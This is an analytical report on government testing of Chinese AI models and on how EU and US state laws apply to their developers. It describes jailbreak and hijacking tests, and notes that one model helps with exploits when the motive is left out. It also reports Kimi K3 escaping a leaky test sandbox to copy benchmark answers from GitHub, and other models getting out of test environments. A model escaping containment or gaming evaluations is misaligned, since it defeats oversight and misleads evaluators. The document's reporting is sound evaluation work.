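DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The slant was in the model's weights, as it was in CrowdStrike's tests of R1.

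The difference between languages is much larger in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so these percentages can't be compared with V3.1's.

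An American company that tested K2 Thinking only in English would have found a mild slant and might have approved the model for a service that also answers customers in Chinese. CAISI did not establish why the model's answers differ between the two languages. Moonshot may have concentrated on censoring answers in Chinese because Chinese regulators read that language, or the model may have learned from Chinese text that was already censored.

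### GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better than expected from the DeepSeek results. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and never succeeded. It then used an automated system that invents new attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones.

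GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI wrote, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a bad purpose. Its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, so an attacker who leaves out the motive gets help. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

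GLM-5.2 was not easy to hijack, so a buyer in July 2026 would have been wrong to assume that every Chinese model was. Results of this kind for one model are weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same country.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. They published their assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They therefore had to use a hosted version, presumably Moonshot's own, and they say the hosting arrangements limited them to a small selection of tests.

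| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with a full exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores. The benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.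 K3 scored 32.2%, or about five milestones per flaw, against twelve for the leading American models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, though with only 41 tasks, its true success rate at that final step could still be as high as about 7%.

The network attack is a simulation called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in a small corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker may need only one success, and at a rate of one in ten, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^10).

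In a real company, the failed attempts might alert somebody, but the simulation has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a path that its designers meant models to find. The institutes conclude only that K3, when someone directs it and gives it initial access, can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", a description that fits many small businesses.

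K3's deficit depends heavily on which American models it is compared with. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the American models behind the 76.2% are unnamed. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published two weeks earlier, names its American models, and their ExploitBench scores are much lower. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4% in that report and 24.4% in the later one, so a change in test conditions is unlikely to explain the difference. The unnamed models are probably stronger than any of the three. K3 trails GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both already publicly released, by six to nine points instead of 44.

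The results for the network attack are similar. UK AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and ten runs per model are too few to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 10% one.

The American scores also come from versions of the models that the public can't use. Both institutes ran the closed American models without the filters that normally block some requests, because they wanted to measure the models' ability. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place. Paying customers face the filters and would probably get much less help than 76.2% suggests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests. Its 32.2% is therefore close to what anyone renting the model could get, and someone who retrained it might get more.

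*The Decoder* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may support the charge that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, since Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers. That fits the results, but K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into that skill.

UK AISI and CAISI reached consistent results when they tested GLM-5.2 separately. UK AISI ran it on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that it came closest to Claude Opus 4.6 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). CAISI matched it to the same model using a different set of tests. CAISI's current rating of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run K3 on the same 70 tasks once its weights were released, which would give K3's rating more support.

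### The Kimi K3 "escape"

In August 2026, news spread that K3 had escaped its sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off) during a British government test. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, places the tests in the UK. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, a Bloomberg story, says the sandbox belonged to the AI Security Institute.

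Frontier Security, an American research firm, ran the test, not the institute. RANE's *China Moonshot AI Escapes Sandbox During Testing* (2026) correctly names the firm and gives 5 August as the date it announced the result. The firm reportedly built its sandbox with Inspect, an evaluation framework that UK AISI publishes and CAISI also uses. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* attributes the leak to that sandbox's own network settings.

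Those settings blocked incoming traffic but allowed outgoing requests. According to Business Standard, the firm was testing K3's defensive skills when the model found the gap while inspecting its surroundings. K3 used ordinary command-line tools to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, where the benchmark's solutions were posted, and used them to answer. It did not break into anyone's system. Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, called this "specification gaming", meaning that the model pursued the score and ignored the purpose of the test.

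Singer also told Bloomberg that K3 lacks the guardrails of American models and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The claim about hacking doesn't follow, because looking up an answer takes no hacking skill, and two weeks earlier the institutes had found that K3 could not complete a single exploit. Singer may be right about the guardrails, but showing that would require testing American models in the same leaky sandbox. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also got out of misconfigured test environments that summer, and some then interacted with outside systems, though those models were unreleased or had their safeguards deliberately lowered.

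The incident matters to anyone who relies on test scores, because a high score doesn't measure a model's ability if the model found the answer key. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did as well as the result.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

The most forceful attack on CAISI's work is Hartford's essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls the 2025 report a political hit piece. The essay is a polemic, and Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes open-weight models that don't refuse requests, but several of his objections are worth answering.

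He argues that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. He overlooks that one of the four American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, is open-weight. He also calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". NIST's summary gives only a combined 8% for the American models, but if gpt-oss was among the four behind that average, its own rate was at most 32%, far below R1-0528's 94%. Openness alone therefore does not explain DeepSeek's result on that test.

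American open-weight models were also capable enough for a useful comparison. In CAISI's later table, gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench (49.5% to 40%) and lower on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark (42.2% to 50.5%).

Hartford's objection is stronger against the 2026 report on GLM-5.2. The American models in its security and safeguard tests were all closed, and CAISI ran them with their filters on, while it ran the Chinese models with nothing added. CAISI explains that this matches what the public gets from an American company and what a business gets if it hosts the Chinese model itself. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between those two options, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2's looser answers on biology come from its Chinese origin or from the lack of a filter. It also doesn't help a company choose between GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron.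 A fairer test would add an American open-weight model without filters and also run GLM-5.2 with one.

Hartford also complains that the 2025 report blurs the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a copy of the model on the user's own machine, which doesn't. CAISI tested only local copies, so its results don't cover what the app does with data, and CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results. Hartford is also right that the report presents no evidence of a backdoor or spyware in the weights. CAISI did not claim to have found any, although a reader who saw only the Commerce Secretary's remarks might have assumed it had.

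His objection to private benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret, which is a real drawback, but developers can't train on those questions either. The results for V4 Pro suggest how much this secrecy matters. V4 scored within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, the scores were 46% and 63%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6. CAISI says it fixed its own list in advance rather than picking benchmarks for the result. V4 may have seen some of the public questions in training, or it may just be worse at the kinds of work in the private tests.

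CAISI combines benchmarks into one rating using a method borrowed from school examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's chance of success. Ability is measured on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which works better for models with similar strengths than for a model like V4, which is strong in mathematics but weaker in programming.

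The political framing was plainest in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST was more careful, calling the results preliminary and limited to particular test conditions, according to the security news site iHLS. CAISI's mandate is also slanted, since it covers Chinese propaganda but no American equivalent. Another government that wanted to know how American models handle American foreign policy would have to run its own tests.

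But the later reports do not read like advocacy, because they include findings that an office only making a case against Chinese AI would probably have left out. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart, that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

None of the three Chinese developers appears to have responded publicly to the test results. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that a Chinese spokesman called American accusations "groundless", but he was talking about distillation. Responses from the developers would be useful, because Z.ai or DeepSeek could point to a wrong setting or an unfair prompt more easily than anyone else. Z.ai's own published results for GLM-5.2 don't cover hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so they can't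 be compared with CAISI's figures on those subjects.

### A warning after release

Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those 31 models had results published by launch day. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison. Still, for many of these models, an outside test is the only safety information a customer can get.

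CAISI's reports have also started to come sooner after a model's release. The report on DeepSeek's R1 came eight months after release, the one on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after, the one on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after, and the one on K3 one week after. A bank considering K3 in late July could read that the model would assist with exploit development, and could add its own filter or choose another model.

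The K3 report was quick but the narrowest of the government reports, and it still went out of date. Its July results do not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was Moonshot's best model by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

The published tests also leave out the case that matters most for open weights, a model with its refusals removed. CAISI did not test such a version of GLM-5.2, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused. Its biology test recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A health ministry therefore can't learn from the report whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI examined much more closely how the model behaved without refusals and whether its biology answers were correct.

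The two institutes also cannot make a Chinese developer act on their findings. The finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented exploit development was public on 23 July. Moonshot still had sole control of the weights then and could have delayed the release to strengthen the safeguards, but it released the weights on schedule four days later.

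## How the EU AI Act reaches developers outside Europe

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers over Moonshot that CAISI and UK AISI lack. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to record how it trained and tested the model and, in most cases, to hand over the records on request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. Outside testers who download the weights don't get these records, so in principle the Act closes much of this information gap, but getting the records from Beijing is harder.

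### What counts as placing a model on the European market

The Act applies to companies because of what they supply to Europe, wherever they are based. A "provider" is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

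Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU through an API, a cloud service or an app, or when it uploads the model to a public repository for download. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository, so Hugging Face does not become responsible for K3 by storing it.

Moonshot AI's upload of K3 was therefore enough to bring the model within the Act. The API, which opened eleven days earlier, had probably done so already, unless the company turned European customers away. Moonshot could hardly call the release non-commercial, because it charges for the API and requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply, but K3 was released too late to qualify.

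The Act reaches further for finished AI systems, such as chatbots, than for models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing from a London law firm, says that a developer abroad can also come within the Act when people in the EU use its system's output. One picture made in China and shared on European social media might be enough. The Commission has since said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not trigger the duties on its own. The rest of this section covers the duties on models.

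### The duties and the open-source exemption

A developer's duties under the Act depend on the model's licence and on whether the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises compliance with all of these duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
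|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and results, for the AI Office on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
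| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The first four duties come from Article 53, the duty to appoint a representative from Article 54, and the last row from Articles 52 and 55. The Act exempts open-source models from some transparency duties on the theory that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. The European Commission accepts that such a release may reveal little about training data or copyright, so those two duties remain. The weights also don't show how the developer tested the model, but the exemption still lets the developer withhold the test results. For an open-source model below the systemic-risk level, the Act therefore gives the AI Office no right to the technical file that an outside tester would most like to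 see.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require credit to the author and exclude uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. It cannot require a separate commercial licence for particular uses or add a licensing requirement once a user passes a certain size. Charging for use above a certain scale also rules out the exemption, because the Commission treats it as a way of selling the model.

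K3 almost certainly fails this test because Moonshot AI requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement. Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. The licence doesn't mention a fee, but the Commission lists a required commercial agreement among its examples of what disqualifies a licence.

Kimi K2 has a better claim to the open-source exemption. According to Willison, Moonshot added only one condition to the model's MIT licence, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". This is close to ordinary attribution, though a strict reader could object that it applies only to large products. GLM-5.2 has a plain MIT licence, so that objection does not apply. Unless GLM-5.2 carries systemic risk, Z.ai needs no European representative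 or technical file for it, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

### Whether K3 carries systemic risk

A model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. By the same rule of thumb as before, K3 would have crossed that line at about 16 trillion training tokens:

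10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13.

That is only slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. (The guidelines give the same formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it to all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters would overstate the compute 27 times.)

The Commission's rules for counting compute make it more likely that K3 exceeds the threshold. Besides pretraining, a developer must count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale synthetic data pipeline and reinforcement learning. If Moonshot did something similar for K3 and used no more pretraining data than for K2, these steps would have had to add only about 3% to the pretraining compute to bring K3 to 10^25.

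Some compute doesn't count towards the threshold, including compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and another company's training of a model that the developer distilled. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, the compute used to train Claude would not count towards K3's total. Slaughter and May see this as a weakness in the threshold, because a distilled model can gain many of the original model's capabilities with much less compute. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.2 × 10^25.

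A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers are supposed to know in advance, because they allocate computing resources before training starts. If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot's notice was probably due before the launch. K3's model card mentions neither a notification nor a European representative, but the Act doesn't require it to.

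Moonshot could concede that K3 meets the compute threshold and still argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, citing its weak results in the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. That argument would be harder to make because Moonshot advertises K3 as "frontier intelligence" and puts it ahead of Claude Fable 5 on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a test of web research (91.2 to 88.0). Moonshot would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is low.

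Moonshot therefore most likely owes every duty in the table's last column for K3. These duties cover several things that an auditor can't learn from the weights, such as whether anything went wrong inside the company and how secure the model was before release. They also continue for the model's whole life. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's original pretraining run, the Commission would treat the two as one model and add the new training to K3's total. The duty to keep reducing systemic risk is poorly suited to an open-weight model, because Moonshot can't control the released copies.

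### When a company that changes a model becomes its provider

Companies such as Applied Compute retrain K3 for customers. Under the European Commission's one-third test, such a company normally becomes the provider, and so responsible for the result, only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute.

Nobody outside Moonshot knows K3's original compute. If a company modifying the model can neither find nor estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 5.3 trillion tokens of further training for K3. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a hundred times lower, or about 53 billion tokens. A company that retrains K3 on 100 billion tokens would exceed the lower limit but remain far below the higher one. Which limit applies depends on whether K3 is classified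 as having systemic risk, which the company may have no way to check.

A modifier that becomes the provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now, but Cursor's coding model may be one of them. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, and that Lee Robinson of Cursor had disclosed that the compute was split into one quarter and three quarters, presumably between Moonshot's base model and Cursor's own training. If Cursor's share was one quarter, it used a third as much compute as Moonshot, which is exactly at the threshold. If its share was three quarters, it used three times as much. Assuming that Moonshot used about as much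 compute for K2.5 as for K2, the finished model would then have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, because the Commission also counts the compute used to train inherited weights. Cursor, an American company, would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk while knowing little or nothing about the data used to train its base model.

The compute test doesn't cover the modification that security officials worry about most, which is removing a model's refusals. This takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so someone who did it to K3 and posted the result would normally not become the modified model's provider. The Commission defends the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk. That implies the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. On this reading, Moonshot's risk assessment for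 K3 should include worst-case retraining like the retraining OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers six days after Moonshot posted K3's weights. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

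The AI Office began with requests for information, probably on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, while a legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he was better placed to know when the letters arrived.

According to the Mondaq analysis, one set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the recipients of the first set, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A Chinese developer that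 had published no summary and had never spoken to the AI Office would fit the second group, but neither account mentions a Chinese company. It is therefore unclear whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba received a request or replied to one.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about their legal force. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. According to the Mondaq analysis, the rules for models are stricter, and a company can be fined for ignoring a request. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. The analysis expects evaluations to follow but reports none so far.

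The AI Office unit that will use the new powers is small, with 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The requests about training data alone went to almost that many companies, and Slaughter and May expect the number of models above the compute threshold to grow. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on a model. A whistleblower could supply internal records that a developer refuses to hand over, though an employee in Beijing might take a considerable personal risk by doing so.

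Developers can simplify their dealings with the AI Office by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce their fines. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Slaughter and May doubt that signing is worthwhile, because the code seems to go beyond the Act in places, yet following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

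More requests for access would matter less to Moonshot than to OpenAI, because the AI Office can already download and test K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. For open-weight models, the power to demand documents adds the most, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### What a recall could achieve

A developer can recall a closed model fairly simply by no longer serving customers in the EU. For K3, Moonshot could close its API to Europeans, delete the model files from its Hugging Face page and stop supplying the hosts it has agreements with. The terms of those agreements are private, so it is unclear whether Moonshot could make a host that already has the files stop using them.

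Other copies would remain. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute K3, and no clause lets Moonshot withdraw that permission. A hospital with K3 on its own servers would keep the files and the right to use them. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers, so the recall order would go to Moonshot, not the hospital. The licence requires users to obey the law, but a ban on using K3 would need a different legal basis.

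A recall would still have some effect. Most users of K3 depend on a host, and a host with lawyers and European customers would probably not want to keep selling a model the Commission had ordered off the market. A recall would have much less effect on a smaller model that runs on a single computer.

### How much leverage the European market gives

Companies change their products to stay in Europe. Slaughter and May say Anthropic has already made changes worldwide to comply with the Act, and they describe the anger when it announced a watermark for Claude's text. A large Chinese company has similar reasons to cooperate. Alibaba owns the shopping site AliExpress, which does a lot of business in Europe, and a fine of 3% of the group's worldwide turnover would come to billions of euros.

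The threat of a fine is much weaker against a developer with no office, staff or money in the EU. The Commission can have a fine collected in the member states, but nothing obliges a Chinese court to collect it. The Act requires a representative in the EU partly so that the AI Office has someone to deal with, but a company that intends to ignore the Act won't appoint one. There is a precedent in data protection, where DeepSeek told Italy's regulator in 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

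Moonshot is somewhere in between. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, a significant sum for a young company but one it could refuse to pay. Losing access to Europe might cost Moonshot more, because it sells access to K3 and may earn money from its agreements with hosts. Requiring those agreements disqualified Moonshot from the open-source exemption, but it also gave the company a commercial reason to stay on good terms with regulators wherever the hosts do business. A developer that releases its weights under the MIT licence and sells nothing in Europe has no such reason. The Act probably has the most influence over Chinese developers that operate like ordinary software companies, and very little over those that only give their weights away.

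A developer under pressure can also exclude Europe from its licence. Tencent (2025), another large Chinese technology company, begins the licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 by excluding the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU is normally still the provider when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

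A licence clause that excludes EU users may not be enough to keep a model outside the Act if people in the EU can still download it. Slaughter and May note that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems doubts whether terms of use are sufficient on their own, and a court might take the same view of models.

If the exclusion does work, the AI Office gains a provider it can reach, but that provider knows much less about the model than its original developer. A German software company that built a product on such a model would have to document the training and summarise the training data of a model it had only downloaded. It could describe its own changes and run its own tests, but it would have to ask the Chinese developer for the rest, and that developer would have no obligations under these rules.

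## Whether US state transparency and audit laws cover Chinese developers

Moonshot probably has to give the European Commission a technical file on Kimi K3, but it almost certainly has no duties under the AI safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Those laws apply to developers of the most advanced models, and their compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. No Chinese developer is known to have released a model above it. None of the laws exempts foreign companies, so a single training run above the threshold could bring a Chinese developer under them. A state would then have to enforce its law against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

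### What the laws require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act the same year and rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Illinois came third with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

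| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from January 2028 |
| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
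| Statement naming owners and contacts | No | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Large developers, every year from January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer's central duty is to write the framework, in which it explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release them, secures unreleased weights and controls internal use. The company chooses the methods, but the law then requires it to follow them (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

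A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Many complaints about Chinese models fall outside this definition. Even if these laws applied to DeepSeek, they would not require the company to explain its model's censored answers or the flaws in code the model writes for a customer in Tibet.

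Illinois goes furthest because it requires an audit. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read the unredacted versions on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor would get some of the internal records that nobody can find in K3's weights. But the audit checks whether the company met its duties and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

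The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. This rule fits open-weight models poorly because anyone can copy them, so their deployment has no obvious end.

California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and has since passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, approved on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that, from January 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers.

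Z.ai could volunteer for an audit under SB 813, perhaps to reassure American banks. The text defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only downloads GLM-5.2 and tests it would probably not need a designation or an invitation.

### Three tests for a foreign developer

A Chinese developer is subject to the full set of duties in these laws only if it exceeds the compute and revenue thresholds and has a sufficient link to the US state in question.

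| Developer | Released model above 10^26 operations? | Group revenue above $500 million? | Link to the states | Result in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None estimated | Unknown; a related hedge fund's revenue may count | Downloads, app, API | Outside |
| Moonshot | None estimated; K3 is probably at 1 to 3 × 10^25 | Unknown | Downloads, API, agreements with large hosts | Outside |
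| Z.ai | None estimated | Probably not | Downloads, API | Outside |
| Alibaba | None estimated | Yes, many times over | Downloads, cloud service, American subsidiaries | Outside |

Compute decides all four cases. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed 10^26, and that Epoch AI puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10^25. Among Alibaba's largest models is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 95 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold:

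10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14.

That is almost four times the 45 trillion tokens reported for Inkling. Chinese labs are short of chips, and ChinaTalk notes that they often choose mixture-of-experts designs like K3's, whose operation counts understate their capability. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold despite doing poorly in CAISI's security tests.

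The gap may not last. Alibaba already meets the revenue threshold, so a training run five times the size of China's largest would immediately make it a large frontier developer. If trends continue, around 30 models from all countries will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, according to a projection cited on JD Supra. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run of that size, long before release, so Alibaba could already be one without anyone outside the company knowing.

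The revenue test counts a group's gross revenue from any business in any country, so Alibaba's online shopping revenue counts. DeepSeek is harder to classify because it is privately held and shares a founder with the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count if the same person controls both. The test matters mainly for punishment, since all three laws reserve the fines in the table for large developers. If Moonshot crossed the compute threshold with revenue below $500 million, it would have to issue a short transparency report and report incidents, but a state could not impose those fines if it failed to do so. The transparency report covers details such as release date, languages and intended uses, and a model card with that information is enough.

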